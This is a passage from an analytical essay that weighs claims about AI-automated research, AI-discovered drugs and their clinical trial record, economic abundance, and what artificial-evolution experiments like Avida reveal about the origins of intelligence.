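The largest AI companies have been automating parts of their research with ordinary language models. Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code, Salvaggio reports. OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't mention this in its 81-page technical description of the model. Agents have also beaten human experts at narrow tasks, such as making a small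 language model's training more efficient.

The share of code that an AI writes doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is very uncertain, comes closer to measuring that. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra year's worth of progress, Anthropic made two years' worth with AI and would have made about 1.2 without it, so AI made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. That would be a large effect on benchmark scores, but those can rise without anyone learning anything new about the world.

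Companies' own accounts need similar caution. METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Part of that evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticized the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

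It is unclear whether such results support the manual path or Clune's. In 2019 he expected learned components to replace hand-designed ones, and a company whose AI writes most of its code has moved some way toward that. Hardly any leading laboratory still follows a purely manual path.

But writing code for a purpose that somebody else has chosen is far from being an algorithm that learns to produce general AI. Zitong Yang told Schlak that people still decide what the AI should improve. The companies' results support Clune's prediction that AI research can be automated, but not his further view that an open-ended process will do better at very ambitious aims, because nobody has shown that open-ended search produced those results. The results also make his approach less necessary, since conventional laboratories may be able to get most of the acceleration from language models under human direction.

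### More output and more knowledge

Even a large increase in research output might not make knowledge grow much faster. Suppose a program like the AI Scientist writes 1,000 papers at $6 each, or $6,000 in total, and ten of them contain something true and new. An expert who needs five hours to check each paper would spend 5,000 hours finding those ten, or 500 hours per discovery. Making the papers ten times cheaper would not reduce that time.

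Submissions to AI conferences were already growing exponentially, and the organizers have struggled to find qualified reviewers. Bad papers from machines would make the shortage worse. Beel and colleagues thought that a reviewer who only skimmed a paper might not distinguish the AI Scientist's work from a human's. Papers that cost little to generate still take time to read, so the people who read them may do less research of their own.

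AlphaEvolve avoids this problem because its evaluator can reject a thousand bad programs without taking up anyone's time. This suggests that automated search will speed up science most in fields where answers can be checked easily and reliably. These include much of mathematics and software engineering and some parts of AI research, which is partly why the companies begin there. Medicine mostly doesn't qualify, since a promising drug still has to be tested on cells, animals and people.

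Better language models could help these systems speed up science if they learned to judge research as well as produce it. Kirgis and his co-authors found that AI reviewers could already identify many of the faults that human experts later complained about, but the agents couldn't respond to criticism by thinking of a better experiment. Open-ended search is supposed to supply that kind of invention, but so far it has done so mainly on problems where people had already decided what to look for and how to score it.

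## Whether more capable AI would cure disease and end scarcity

Clune hopes that superintelligence could cure all diseases. Each cure requires finding a target in the body, designing a drug that acts on it, testing the drug in people, getting a regulator to approve it, and delivering it to patients. AI already helps find targets and design drugs, but there is much less evidence that it helps with the later steps, which take most of the time and where most drugs fail.

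Few of the systems behind this evidence are open-ended. Most search for a molecule or target that meets a specification, then stop. Their results are therefore evidence about a benefit that any route to advanced AI would bring.

### Finding a target and designing a drug

A drug's target is usually a protein whose activity the drug can change. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which takes far less work than measuring them in a laboratory. The predictions help chemists design molecules that fit a target, but chemists can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking it would make a patient better. Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet company that builds on AlphaFold, has raised at least $7.7 billion without testing a drug in people or announcing which drugs it is working on, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in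 the spotlight*.

Other programs propose the hypothesis itself. Google's AI co-scientist and Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, use language models to suggest new uses for existing drugs, and some of their suggestions have worked on cells in the laboratory. The co-scientist is closer to open-ended search than most of these systems because it ranks its hypotheses against one another and evolves the better ones, though a scientist still sets the goal. Many drugs that work on cells fail in people, so these results are only promising leads.

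Large drug companies say AI is saving them substantial time. Novartis used to take three years to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate and now takes 18 months to two years, according to *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan. Novo Nordisk has cut the time it takes to design, make and test new molecules from about 64 weeks (eight rounds of eight weeks) to 12 (three rounds of four weeks). Novartis also says AI helped it find five targets for kidney disease.

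These are the companies' own figures, and outsiders can't easily check them. Sanofi's head of computational research is more cautious about his own company, expecting AI to shorten early discovery by 20% to 25% within two years and perhaps by half within five. He also says the models break down quickly without data to train on, and that Sanofi may need some time to extend the gains beyond the diseases where it has the most data. Both Sanofi and Novo Nordisk refuse to give their proprietary data to the leading AI laboratories for training.

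Despite faster discovery, the number of AI-enabled drug candidates in clinical trials has grown only modestly so far. Researchers counted 129 in March 2026, compared with about 117 eight months earlier. Most of the 129 were at an early stage.

### The trial of rentosertib

Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs, is the best single test of whether AI can handle both early steps. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to choose a protein called TNIK as the target and another to generate molecules that would block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a candidate for preclinical development. The company then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

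Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported the first trial in patients. It was a phase 2a trial, an early test that mainly looks at safety while watching for signs that a drug works. The 71 patients, at 21 sites in China, stayed on their usual medicines and took part for up to 12 weeks. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the researchers assigned them at random, in equal proportions, to one of four groups:

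- 30 mg of rentosertib once a day
- 30 mg twice a day
- 60 mg once a day
- a placebo

AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that patients in all four groups had side effects at similar rates. The rarer problems included liver damage, diarrhea and low potassium. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that lung capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out, rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the top dose and fell by 20.3 mL on the placebo.

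A difference of almost 119 mL is encouraging in a disease that normally gets worse. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have changed the average a lot. Twelve weeks is also short for a chronic illness, and the trial can't show whether the drug helps people live longer.

Insilico has started a much better test, a phase 3 trial whose first patient received the drug in September 2026. It plans to treat about 320 people at 47 Chinese centres for a year, with a placebo for comparison. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. If so, the gap between the two sets of results will be nearly three times as long as all the work from finding the target to choosing the candidate.

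In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico Medicine's scientists say that the company now takes 13 months on average to choose a drug candidate, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years, but that this won't matter if the drugs don't succeed in trials.

### How AI-discovered drugs do in trials

Phase I trials test whether a drug is safe and help determine the dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase II trials test whether it seems to work, in up to several hundred patients. Phase III trials usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that about 70% of drugs get through phase I, 33% through phase II and 25% to 30% through phase III.

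Several groups have measured how AI-discovered drugs compare with others in clinical trials. The first analysis, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), looked at companies built around AI. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a count by the data company PitchBook, and PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a figure from November 2026. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a comparison between small companies that use AI and similar ones that don't.

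| Source | Phase I success | Phase II success | Phase II comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* | 80–90% | About 40% | Similar to historical averages |
| BioSpace | Above the industry's 40–65% | 40% | 29% for the industry |
| Roland | 75% | No figure | On par with similar companies |
| PYMNTS | No figure | 45% | 29% for the industry |

The evidence that AI-generated molecules do better than ordinary drugs in phase I is fairly convincing. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 had completed phase I by the end of 2023 and 21 had succeeded. Whether they also do better in phase II depends on which success rate one uses for ordinary drugs, since the sources disagree. The counts may also include many of the same trials, so they may not confirm one another.

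The sample is also very small. PitchBook's 40% apparently comes from four successes in ten completed trials. Even if AI made no difference and the true rate were 29%, ten trials would produce at least four successes about a third of the time. Telling a true rate of 40% from one of 29% with reasonable confidence would take about 140 completed trials, more than the number of AI-enabled drugs now in testing across all phases.

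It matters which phase AI improves. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that phase I mostly tests the molecule, including how safe it is and how the body absorbs it, while phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. A high success rate in phase I followed by an ordinary one in phase II would mean AI designs good molecules but doesn't yet choose better targets.

Even the phase I results may make AI look better than it is. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues point out that most AI programmes work on biology that scientists already understand well, where safety problems are less likely. Roland's data fit this, since the largest share of the programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. PitchBook suggests instead that better choice of targets may explain the phase I results,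 but better targets should mainly improve results in phase II.

Some drugs developed with AI have also failed outright. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, describes a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI and that never got past an early trial. IntuitionLabs lists three more. BenevolentAI's BEN-2293 didn't work well enough, Exscientia's DSP-1181 ended after phase I, and Schrödinger stopped testing SGR-2921 after the treatment killed two patients. Most drugs fail, so these few failures don't count heavily against AI, but they do show that a computer's prediction can't replace a trial.

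### Approval and delivery

By November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Zasocitinib, which some people describe as such a drug, has passed phase 3. It is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, which causes itchy, scaly patches of skin, and it blocks a protein called TYK2. Its owner, Takeda, ran two trials with 693 and 1,108 participants. After 16 weeks, 71% and 69% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% and 13% on a placebo and 32% and 30% on apremilast, an existing pill. The FDA expects to decide whether to approve zasocitinib in the first quarter of 2027.

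This is an excellent result for patients, but AI may not deserve much of the credit. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning and physics-based simulations. Takeda's Graham Heap told Dermatology Times that AI greatly increases the number of compounds researchers can design and screen. But Nimbus's head of research rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug" for a compound his company identified in 2020. Scientists already knew about the target, so AI helped at most with the design.

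Zasocitinib isn't a cure either. After 16 weeks, only 33% of patients in one trial and 25% in the other had completely clear skin. Aliza Apple runs a programme at Eli Lilly that shares AI models with smaller companies. She told Reuters "it would be great" for people who claim AI can cure all disease "to cure one", and said they are overstating what it can do.

The FDA's review of zasocitinib should take only months, so a faster review would save little time. The evidence the FDA demands beforehand affects the timetable much more. In November the agency refused to approve ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics, because a phase 3 trial hadn't shown that patients lived longer. An AI can't easily avoid such a requirement by argument, and patients have good reason to want it.

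Advocates give the least attention to getting treatments to patients. Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* reports one view that rentosertib would struggle to displace older drugs, despite their side effects and limited benefits, because those drugs are about to lose patent protection and become cheaper. A better drug may reach few patients if health systems won't pay for it. People also still die of malaria and tuberculosis, which doctors know how to treat. Those patients need access to existing medicines, and a new discovery would help them little unless it made the medicines cheaper or easier to deliver.

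### Why better candidates matter more than faster ones

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including four before human trials. If AI eliminated those four years, the other eight would remain. The 12 to 18 months that Novartis actually saved would shorten the whole process by about a tenth.

Eight years for trials and approval is also optimistic. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), clinical development across the industry took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Roland attributes this to longer trials, partly because of slow enrolment, and longer gaps between trials. Testing therefore took longer in the same year that some companies were speeding up their early research. For cancer, which includes Clune's example of leukemia, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate of 10.8 years for the three trial phases, with a less than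 5% chance of passing all of them.

That failure rate is where AI could do the most good. With the FDA's typical figures, taking the middle of its range for phase III, the chance that a drug entering trials passes all three phases is

$$0.70 \times 0.33 \times 0.275 \approx 0.064.$$

About six in every 100 candidates succeed. Suppose an industry starts work on 100 candidates every year for 40 years, and each success reaches patients 12 years after work on it began. The table compares this industry with three improved versions of it.

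| Change | Years to reach patients | Successes per 100 candidates | Total successes after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6.4 | 178 |
| Instant discovery | 8 | 6.4 | 203 |
| Phase I success rises to 87.5% | 12 | 7.9 | 222 |
| Phase II success doubles to 66% | 12 | 12.7 | 356 |

Instant discovery would give patients every drug four years earlier, but this is a one-time gain. Doubling the phase II success rate would produce twice as many drugs for as long as the improvement lasts. Even the smaller improvement in phase I, which AI may already have achieved, would do more over 40 years than instant discovery if the additional drugs succeed in later phases as often as the others.

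The example assumes that faster discovery doesn't increase the number of candidates. If companies used the time they saved to start more projects, the gain from speed would be larger, but they would need money and patients to test the extra drugs. Better candidates avoid much of this problem because fewer trials fail.

### Bottlenecks and the compressed century

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new technology changes the world only as fast as people and institutions can adopt it. Many drug researchers apply the same reasoning to medicine. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor at the University of Chicago who helped count the 129 drugs in trials, expects the number of AI drugs to rise sharply over the next few years. But he doesn't know whether they will succeed more often, and he doubts they will be approved any sooner, because human trials and regulators are the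 bottleneck.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that AI could compress decades of biological progress into a few years. When the company went public in November 2026, he spoke about his father, who died of a disease shortly before researchers found a cure. He accepts that trials and experiments will still take time, but believes AI can speed them up substantially.

Amodei can reasonably argue that many trials are long and large because the drugs barely work. In one of the zasocitinib trials, 71% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% on the placebo. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need only about ten patients in each group to detect a difference that big, but about 730 in each to detect an increase from 11% to 16%. A superintelligence that invented much more powerful drugs could therefore use much smaller trials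 to prove that they work.

That argument applies much less to whether a drug is safe than to whether it works. A side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000 will probably go unseen in a trial of a few hundred people. Researchers need to treat about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. However intelligent AI becomes, they would also still have to wait five years to see what happens to a patient after five years. This is a good reason to go slowly when treating an otherwise healthy person with mild psoriasis, but a much weaker one when treating somebody dying of leukemia, and regulators could reasonably accept more uncertainty for such patients.

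Some of the delay also has nothing to do with biology. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial gives each patient one year of treatment but will take about three years from the first dose to the main results. Recruiting patients presumably takes up much of the extra time, and AI might help find them faster. Sanofi says it saved at least a year on an asthma drug by using AI to skip a separate dose-finding study. If companies can do this routinely and safely, the bottleneck is less severe than Haque suggests.

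The more important question is whether AI can learn to choose drug targets well. An AI that understood human biology much better than any scientist would send fewer useless drugs into trials, which, as the worked example shows, would help far more than speed. The bottleneck argument does little to weaken this case, since it concerns how long each trial takes. But understanding has to come from data. Much of the best data about how drugs affect people comes from trials, and the companies that own it are reluctant to share it. Even a brilliant AI could therefore have to wait for trial results to learn which of its theories is right.

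Amodei's view would gain a lot of support if, say, 60% of drugs with AI-chosen targets passed phase II, over a hundred or more trials, or if clinical development across the industry fell from ten years to five without more drugs proving unsafe later. The number of new medicines is another test. Companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025, and they would have to launch nearly 400 a year to fit 50 years of progress at that rate into ten. If AI candidates keep doing well in phase I but get only average results in phase II, and clinical development still takes ten years, the sceptics will have been right about the AI of this period.

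These results are limited evidence about superintelligence, because nobody has tested one. They do show that curing disease takes enough data, willing patients, regulators who trust the results and somebody to pay for the drugs, as well as a very intelligent machine. Clune's claim that superintelligence *could* cure all diseases may be true, but the present evidence gives no good reason to expect those cures soon after superintelligence is built.

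It also gives no reason to think that an open-ended system would do better than the conventional ones already in use. AI companies that sell ordinary language models are working with drug companies on new treatments, and Anthropic has opened its own laboratory. Recursive could claim credit for the cures only if it overtook these companies in medicine by enough to matter after years of trials. A system that arrived two years earlier might lose much of its lead waiting for the same trial sites.

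### Education, abundance and the environment

Of the benefits Clune promises, almost free personal teaching for everyone depends least on superintelligence. Existing language models can already explain most school subjects and answer as many questions as a pupil has, at any hour. If that is enough to educate a child, more dangerous AI isn't needed for this purpose. If it isn't enough, the child may also need a teacher who notices when they have stopped trying, or a home with electricity. Randomised trials can measure how much AI tutors help, but the pupils have to take the final test without the tutor, because a program that supplies answers could improve their homework while teaching them very little. The trials would also have to include children who don't go to school, because Clune's promise is to everyone and a motivated student with a laptop is the easiest person to help.

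Abundance, like cures, depends on every part of a process, so making one part cheaper helps only as much as the other parts allow. If AI did a fraction $s$ of the work for free and the rest cost the same as before, prices could fall at most to $1-s$ of their old level. With $s$ at one half, a house would still cost half as much as it does today, and its land might cost more if everyone had more money to spend on it. Robots could raise $s$ a long way, so this limit doesn't rule out abundance, but faster coding or molecule design is weak evidence about the future price of food and housing. Even if total wealth were abundant, many people would remain poor if the owners of the machines kept most of it. Preventing that would take political action, which could begin with the wealth that already exists.

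Clune is partly right that people lack the knowledge to meet their wants without damaging the environment. Better batteries and working fusion power, which GV hopes Recursive's machine will deliver, would make it much easier to stop burning coal. But people already know how to build solar farms and leave forests standing, and often they don't because somebody would lose money. New designs also need factories and power stations, which take years to build. Meanwhile, AI already uses a great deal of electricity, while the savings its advocates hope for are mostly in the future. AlphaEvolve has made some of Google's data centres more efficient, but a saving of that kind reduces total energy use only if the company doesn't use it to run more AI, and Recursive's partners at Amazon expect self-improving AI to need ever more computing power. To show that AI is helping the environment overall, somebody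 would have to measure the energy it saves across the economy and subtract what it consumes.

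## What artificial evolution has taught about the origins of intelligence

Any kind of advanced AI could bring cures and abundance, but Clune expects an explanation of how intelligence arises to come mainly from AI-GAs. People can already check part of this promise, because biologists and computer scientists have spent decades evolving small programs to learn how natural evolution works.

### What an AI-GA would have to show

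Clune hopes that repeated runs of an AI-GA would reveal the conditions for intelligence. To find out whether predators are necessary, for example, researchers could run a simulated world many times with and without them. If intelligence sometimes arose without predators, they would not be necessary. Maynard Smith complained that nobody can do this with the Earth.

The share of runs in which intelligence evolved would give its probability under the simulated conditions. To estimate how common intelligence is elsewhere in the universe, researchers would also need to know how many planets have such conditions, which they cannot learn from a simulation.

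Clune's most ambitious hope is that different runs might produce a variety of minds. He suggests that researchers could design AI-GAs to find kinds of intelligence nobody has made before, and he calls meeting alien civilizations "the ultimate form of cultural travel".

### Complex functions in digital organisms

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), in which Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used software called Avida. Small programs in Avida copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for the computing time they need to reproduce. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could only replicate. Fifteen of its 50 instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing.

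A program received extra computing time for performing logical operations on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The hardest of the nine rewarded operations, called EQU, compares two strings and marks every position where they match. The shortest program the researchers could write to perform EQU had 19 instructions. There are about $5.6\times10^{70}$ possible programs of 50 instructions, so random search had essentially no chance of finding one that performed EQU.

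Lenski and colleagues then varied which operations earned a reward.

| What earned computing time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler operations | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler operations | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more programs on average than those rewarded for every operation, about 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million. If their true chance of success were as high as 6%, all 50 would be unlikely to fail. So some reward for simpler operations was close to necessary, at least in runs of this length. But no particular operation or pair of operations had to be rewarded, because EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two went unrewarded. Rewarding every operation was not sufficient either, since 27 of the 50 populations rewarded this way still failed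 to evolve EQU.

The researchers could also trace every ancestor of a successful program. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 genetic changes, of which 45 were helpful, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The last change before EQU disabled a simpler operation and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers undid that change in the successful program, it could no longer perform EQU. In three of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform EQU depended on the harmful mutation immediately before it.

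The experiment is good evidence that random mutation and selection can build a complex ability from simpler ones, and that some of the steps can be harmful when they occur. Biologists already had reasons to believe the first point, but fossils don't preserve a complete line of descent. The experiment also partly supports Stanley and Lehman's argument about stepping stones, because rewarding only the final goal failed completely. However, people chose the stepping stones in this experiment, and all of them were logical operations, like the goal itself.

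The percentages apply only to Avida. Lenski and colleagues made the rewards grow exponentially with difficulty, and a different schedule might have produced EQU in far fewer or far more populations. EQU also only compares two strings, which is much simpler than intelligent behavior.

### Why brains have modules

Before he proposed AI-GAs, Clune studied why brains and many other biological networks evolved to be modular, meaning that their parts form clusters with many connections inside each cluster and few between clusters. Modularity helps a species adapt because a mutation can alter one cluster without disturbing the others. But this benefit appears only over many generations, so it is unclear why natural selection would strongly favour modularity.

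Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested an old suggestion from neuroscience. Neural connections use energy and material, and selection for wiring that uses less of both might produce modules as a side effect. They evolved small neural networks to detect whether an artificial retina of eight pixels showed an object on both its left and right halves. In 50 trials of 25,000 generations each, they selected networks for accuracy alone. In another 50 of the same length, they also selected for low connection costs, though these costs affected selection only a quarter of the time.

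| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection costs |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials in which the left and right inputs ended up in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations needed to adapt when the question changed from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations needed for the opposite change | 222.5 | 12 |

The modularity score measures how many more connections lie inside modules than one would expect in a random network. The last two rows include only networks that had already reached perfect accuracy.

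Surprisingly, the networks did better when they were also penalized for their connections. The researchers suggest that penalized networks have fewer connections to get right. Modules still evolved when Clune and colleagues scattered the inputs at random, so the modules did not depend on the left and right inputs being physically apart. The result also held when the penalty counted connections and ignored their length. Even on a task that needed all eight pixels at once, the penalty produced more modular networks, though less so than on the divided task.

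So connection costs are enough to produce modules in these networks, even in an environment that never changes. This doesn't show that they produced the modules in real brains. In other simulations, modules evolved without connection costs in environments where the same small problems kept recurring in new combinations, and both causes may have operated in nature. The evidence for connection costs is strongest for nervous systems, where anatomists have found signs that evolution kept the wiring short. For genes and metabolism, Clune and colleagues can only suggest what the costs might be.

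A later study from Clune's group, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), extended the result. It found that networks without connection costs did not become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical, while networks with such costs became both modular and hierarchical. Clune hopes for similar findings on a larger scale, in which a simple condition helps a useful feature of brains to evolve.

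### Getting out what one puts in

A simulation can contain only the conditions its designers thought of, so its results may reflect their assumptions. Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function, EQU, that could be built from simpler useful ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this, and that EQU never evolved when they did not reward the simpler functions.

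That reply is sound but limited. The experiment showed that complexity can evolve when useful intermediate steps exist. It can't show that such steps existed for eyes, language or general intelligence, because the researchers built those steps into the experiment. An AI-GA would have the same limitation. If intelligence arose in a world full of predators and puzzles, we would know that such a world can produce it, but not that our ancestors became intelligent for the same reasons.

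Researchers can reduce the problem by changing their assumptions and seeing which results still hold, as both groups did. They can't do this for assumptions that nobody has noticed. For example, the organisms in the two experiments didn't alter their environment the way early microbes did when they added oxygen to the Earth's atmosphere.

### Why our own existence says little about the odds

Evolution on Earth shows that Clune's approach is possible, but it is weaker evidence than it seems of how easily intelligence evolves.

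Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one in $10^{1000}$ does. Anyone who asks which is true lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so they would observe the same success in both cases. A lottery winner who knew nobody else and had never heard of losing tickets would have the same difficulty estimating the odds of winning.

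Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this position. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You learn that your room is one of the first ten.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers that exists. After heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, while after tails only 1% are. The probability of heads is therefore

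$$\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.01}=\frac{100}{101}.$$

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with many observers. Because tails would create 100 times as many people, this evidence exactly cancels the calculation above, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

The Self-Indication Assumption very strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts it should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite by a trillion trillion to one. The argument is hard to trust because it makes the biology almost irrelevant.

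Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we can learn almost nothing from our own evolution about how likely intelligence is to evolve, but we can learn something from other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from us. Humans could have evolved on a planet without intelligent octopuses, so the existence of octopuses is evidence that it isn't extraordinarily hard for a fairly intelligent animal to evolve from one with a simple nervous system.

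This evidence covers only the middle stage of the evolution of intelligence. Nervous systems, which all these animals inherited, might have been a fluke. The final step from a crow's intelligence to ours might also have been one, although humans may simply have prevented rivals from evolving by taking over the niche.

AI-GAs would have an advantage over natural history here, because researchers would see the failures. Lenski and colleagues knew that EQU evolved in 46% of their fully rewarded populations because they could count the 27 that failed. An observer inside one of the 23 successful populations could not have worked this out. But the advantage would disappear if a laboratory kept adjusting its simulated world until general intelligence appeared and reported only that world, because that success would be selected in much the same way as ours.

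Counting failures also requires many runs. If intelligence arose in one run out of 100, researchers would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Shulman and Bostrom estimated what one run might cost. They assumed $10^{25}$ neurons in all the world's animals and a billion years of evolution, which the computer would have to replay in one year. With simple neuron models that need 1,000 operations a second each, this comes to

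$$10^{25}\times 10^{3}\times 10^{9}=10^{37}$$

operations a second. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed $10^{16}$. A clever design could avoid much of the waste in natural evolution, but they couldn't say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Unless the savings are near the top of that range, nobody will run the experiment 299 times.

### The hard-steps model

The timing of our arrival may provide another clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that the time humans took to evolve is within a factor of two of the Sun's lifetime. He saw no reason why two unrelated processes should take similar times. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet has, and that it appears only on the few planets where it happens to evolve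 unusually fast.

He explained this with a small number of hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), a later paper of his, defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose that $n$ such steps have to happen in order and that each is equally likely to happen in any year once the one before it has happened. The chance of completing them all by time $t$ is then roughly proportional to $t^n$. On planets where they are all completed before life becomes impossible at time $\tau$, the share that finished by time $t$ is

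$$\left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right)^n,$$

and the average time left over at the end is $\tau/(n+1)$.

By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, the Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. Four hard steps would leave about that much time on average. With seven, about 21% ($0.8^7$) of planets where intelligence evolves would have finished the steps as early as ours did, so seven is still plausible. With twenty, about 1% would have. The model therefore counts against the idea that human evolution needed dozens of extremely improbable events.

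We can infer almost nothing about how improbable each evolutionary step was from how long it took. Shulman and Bostrom quote an analogy by the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks and we hear only about successful attempts. In those attempts, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years would take about the same time to pick, because anyone who spent longer ran out of time. If intelligence required four hard steps, it could arise on one suitable planet in a thousand or on one in an astronomically large number.

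### Whether the steps were hard

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. People consider these improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once.

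Something that appears to have happened once may instead have happened repeatedly, with all but one of the lineages dying out and leaving no trace. The ancestors of the amoeba *Paulinella* captured photosynthetic bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants, and only three species of its kind are known. If this had happened a billion years ago and the amoebas had then died out, we would probably never have known. Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have taken all the available resources or changed the planet so much that no other lineage could repeat the step. Life filled the air with oxygen, for example, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

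Mills and colleagues attribute humans' late arrival to the environment. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's atmospheric oxygen for long-term habitation, and the Earth reliably reached that level only about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through its history so far.

These critics of the hard-steps model say they haven't disproved it, and their alternative leaves a lot open. A lack of oxygen explains why nobody like us lived two billion years ago, but humans took another 400 million years to appear once there was enough. The rise of oxygen might also have been a lucky event, in which case the improbable step would be geological rather than biological. Still, they have shown that happening only once is weak evidence that an event was improbable.

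Artificial evolution could help test whether a supposedly hard step in evolution was in fact hard. Separate runs can't crowd each other out, and a computer can record every lineage, including those that die out. If the step happened in most runs, under a wide range of assumptions, the case for its difficulty would be much weaker.

But the existing experiments leave out what may be the most difficult steps. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that two transitions really were hard: the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. Each required a code and something to interpret it at the same time. DNA specifies the machinery that reads DNA, for instance, and neither is of much use without the other. If $C$ is the code and $I$ the interpreter, evolution had to reach a pair that satisfies

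$$I=f(C)\quad\text{and}\quad C=g(I),$$

where $f$ describes how the code specifies the interpreter, and $g$ describes how the resulting organism preserves and copies the code. A population that is slightly off this narrow path tends to drift further away.

Prokopenko and colleagues present this as a conjecture, and they don't measure how improbable either transition was. Several genetic codes may also have existed, with one eliminating the rest. But their argument does reveal a gap in Avida, which started with both a code and its interpreter. Avida's researchers wrote the first self-copying program by hand and supplied the processor that reads it.

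The newer AI-GAs, which start from foundation models, also skip the evolution of language. If Prokopenko and colleagues are right, such a system begins after both of the hardest transitions. It might teach us how an intelligent system becomes more intelligent, but that is not the question Clune asked in 2019. He could reply that somebody should also run AI-GAs without human data. That would answer his question, but it would probably reach general AI much more slowly, so one project is unlikely to both explain the origins of intelligence and produce cures as fast as possible.

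### Producing a mind without understanding it

Clune expects an AI-GA to produce a black box, which may not explain much about intelligence. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said he couldn't understand what he couldn't create, and takes this as a reason to pursue the manual path too.

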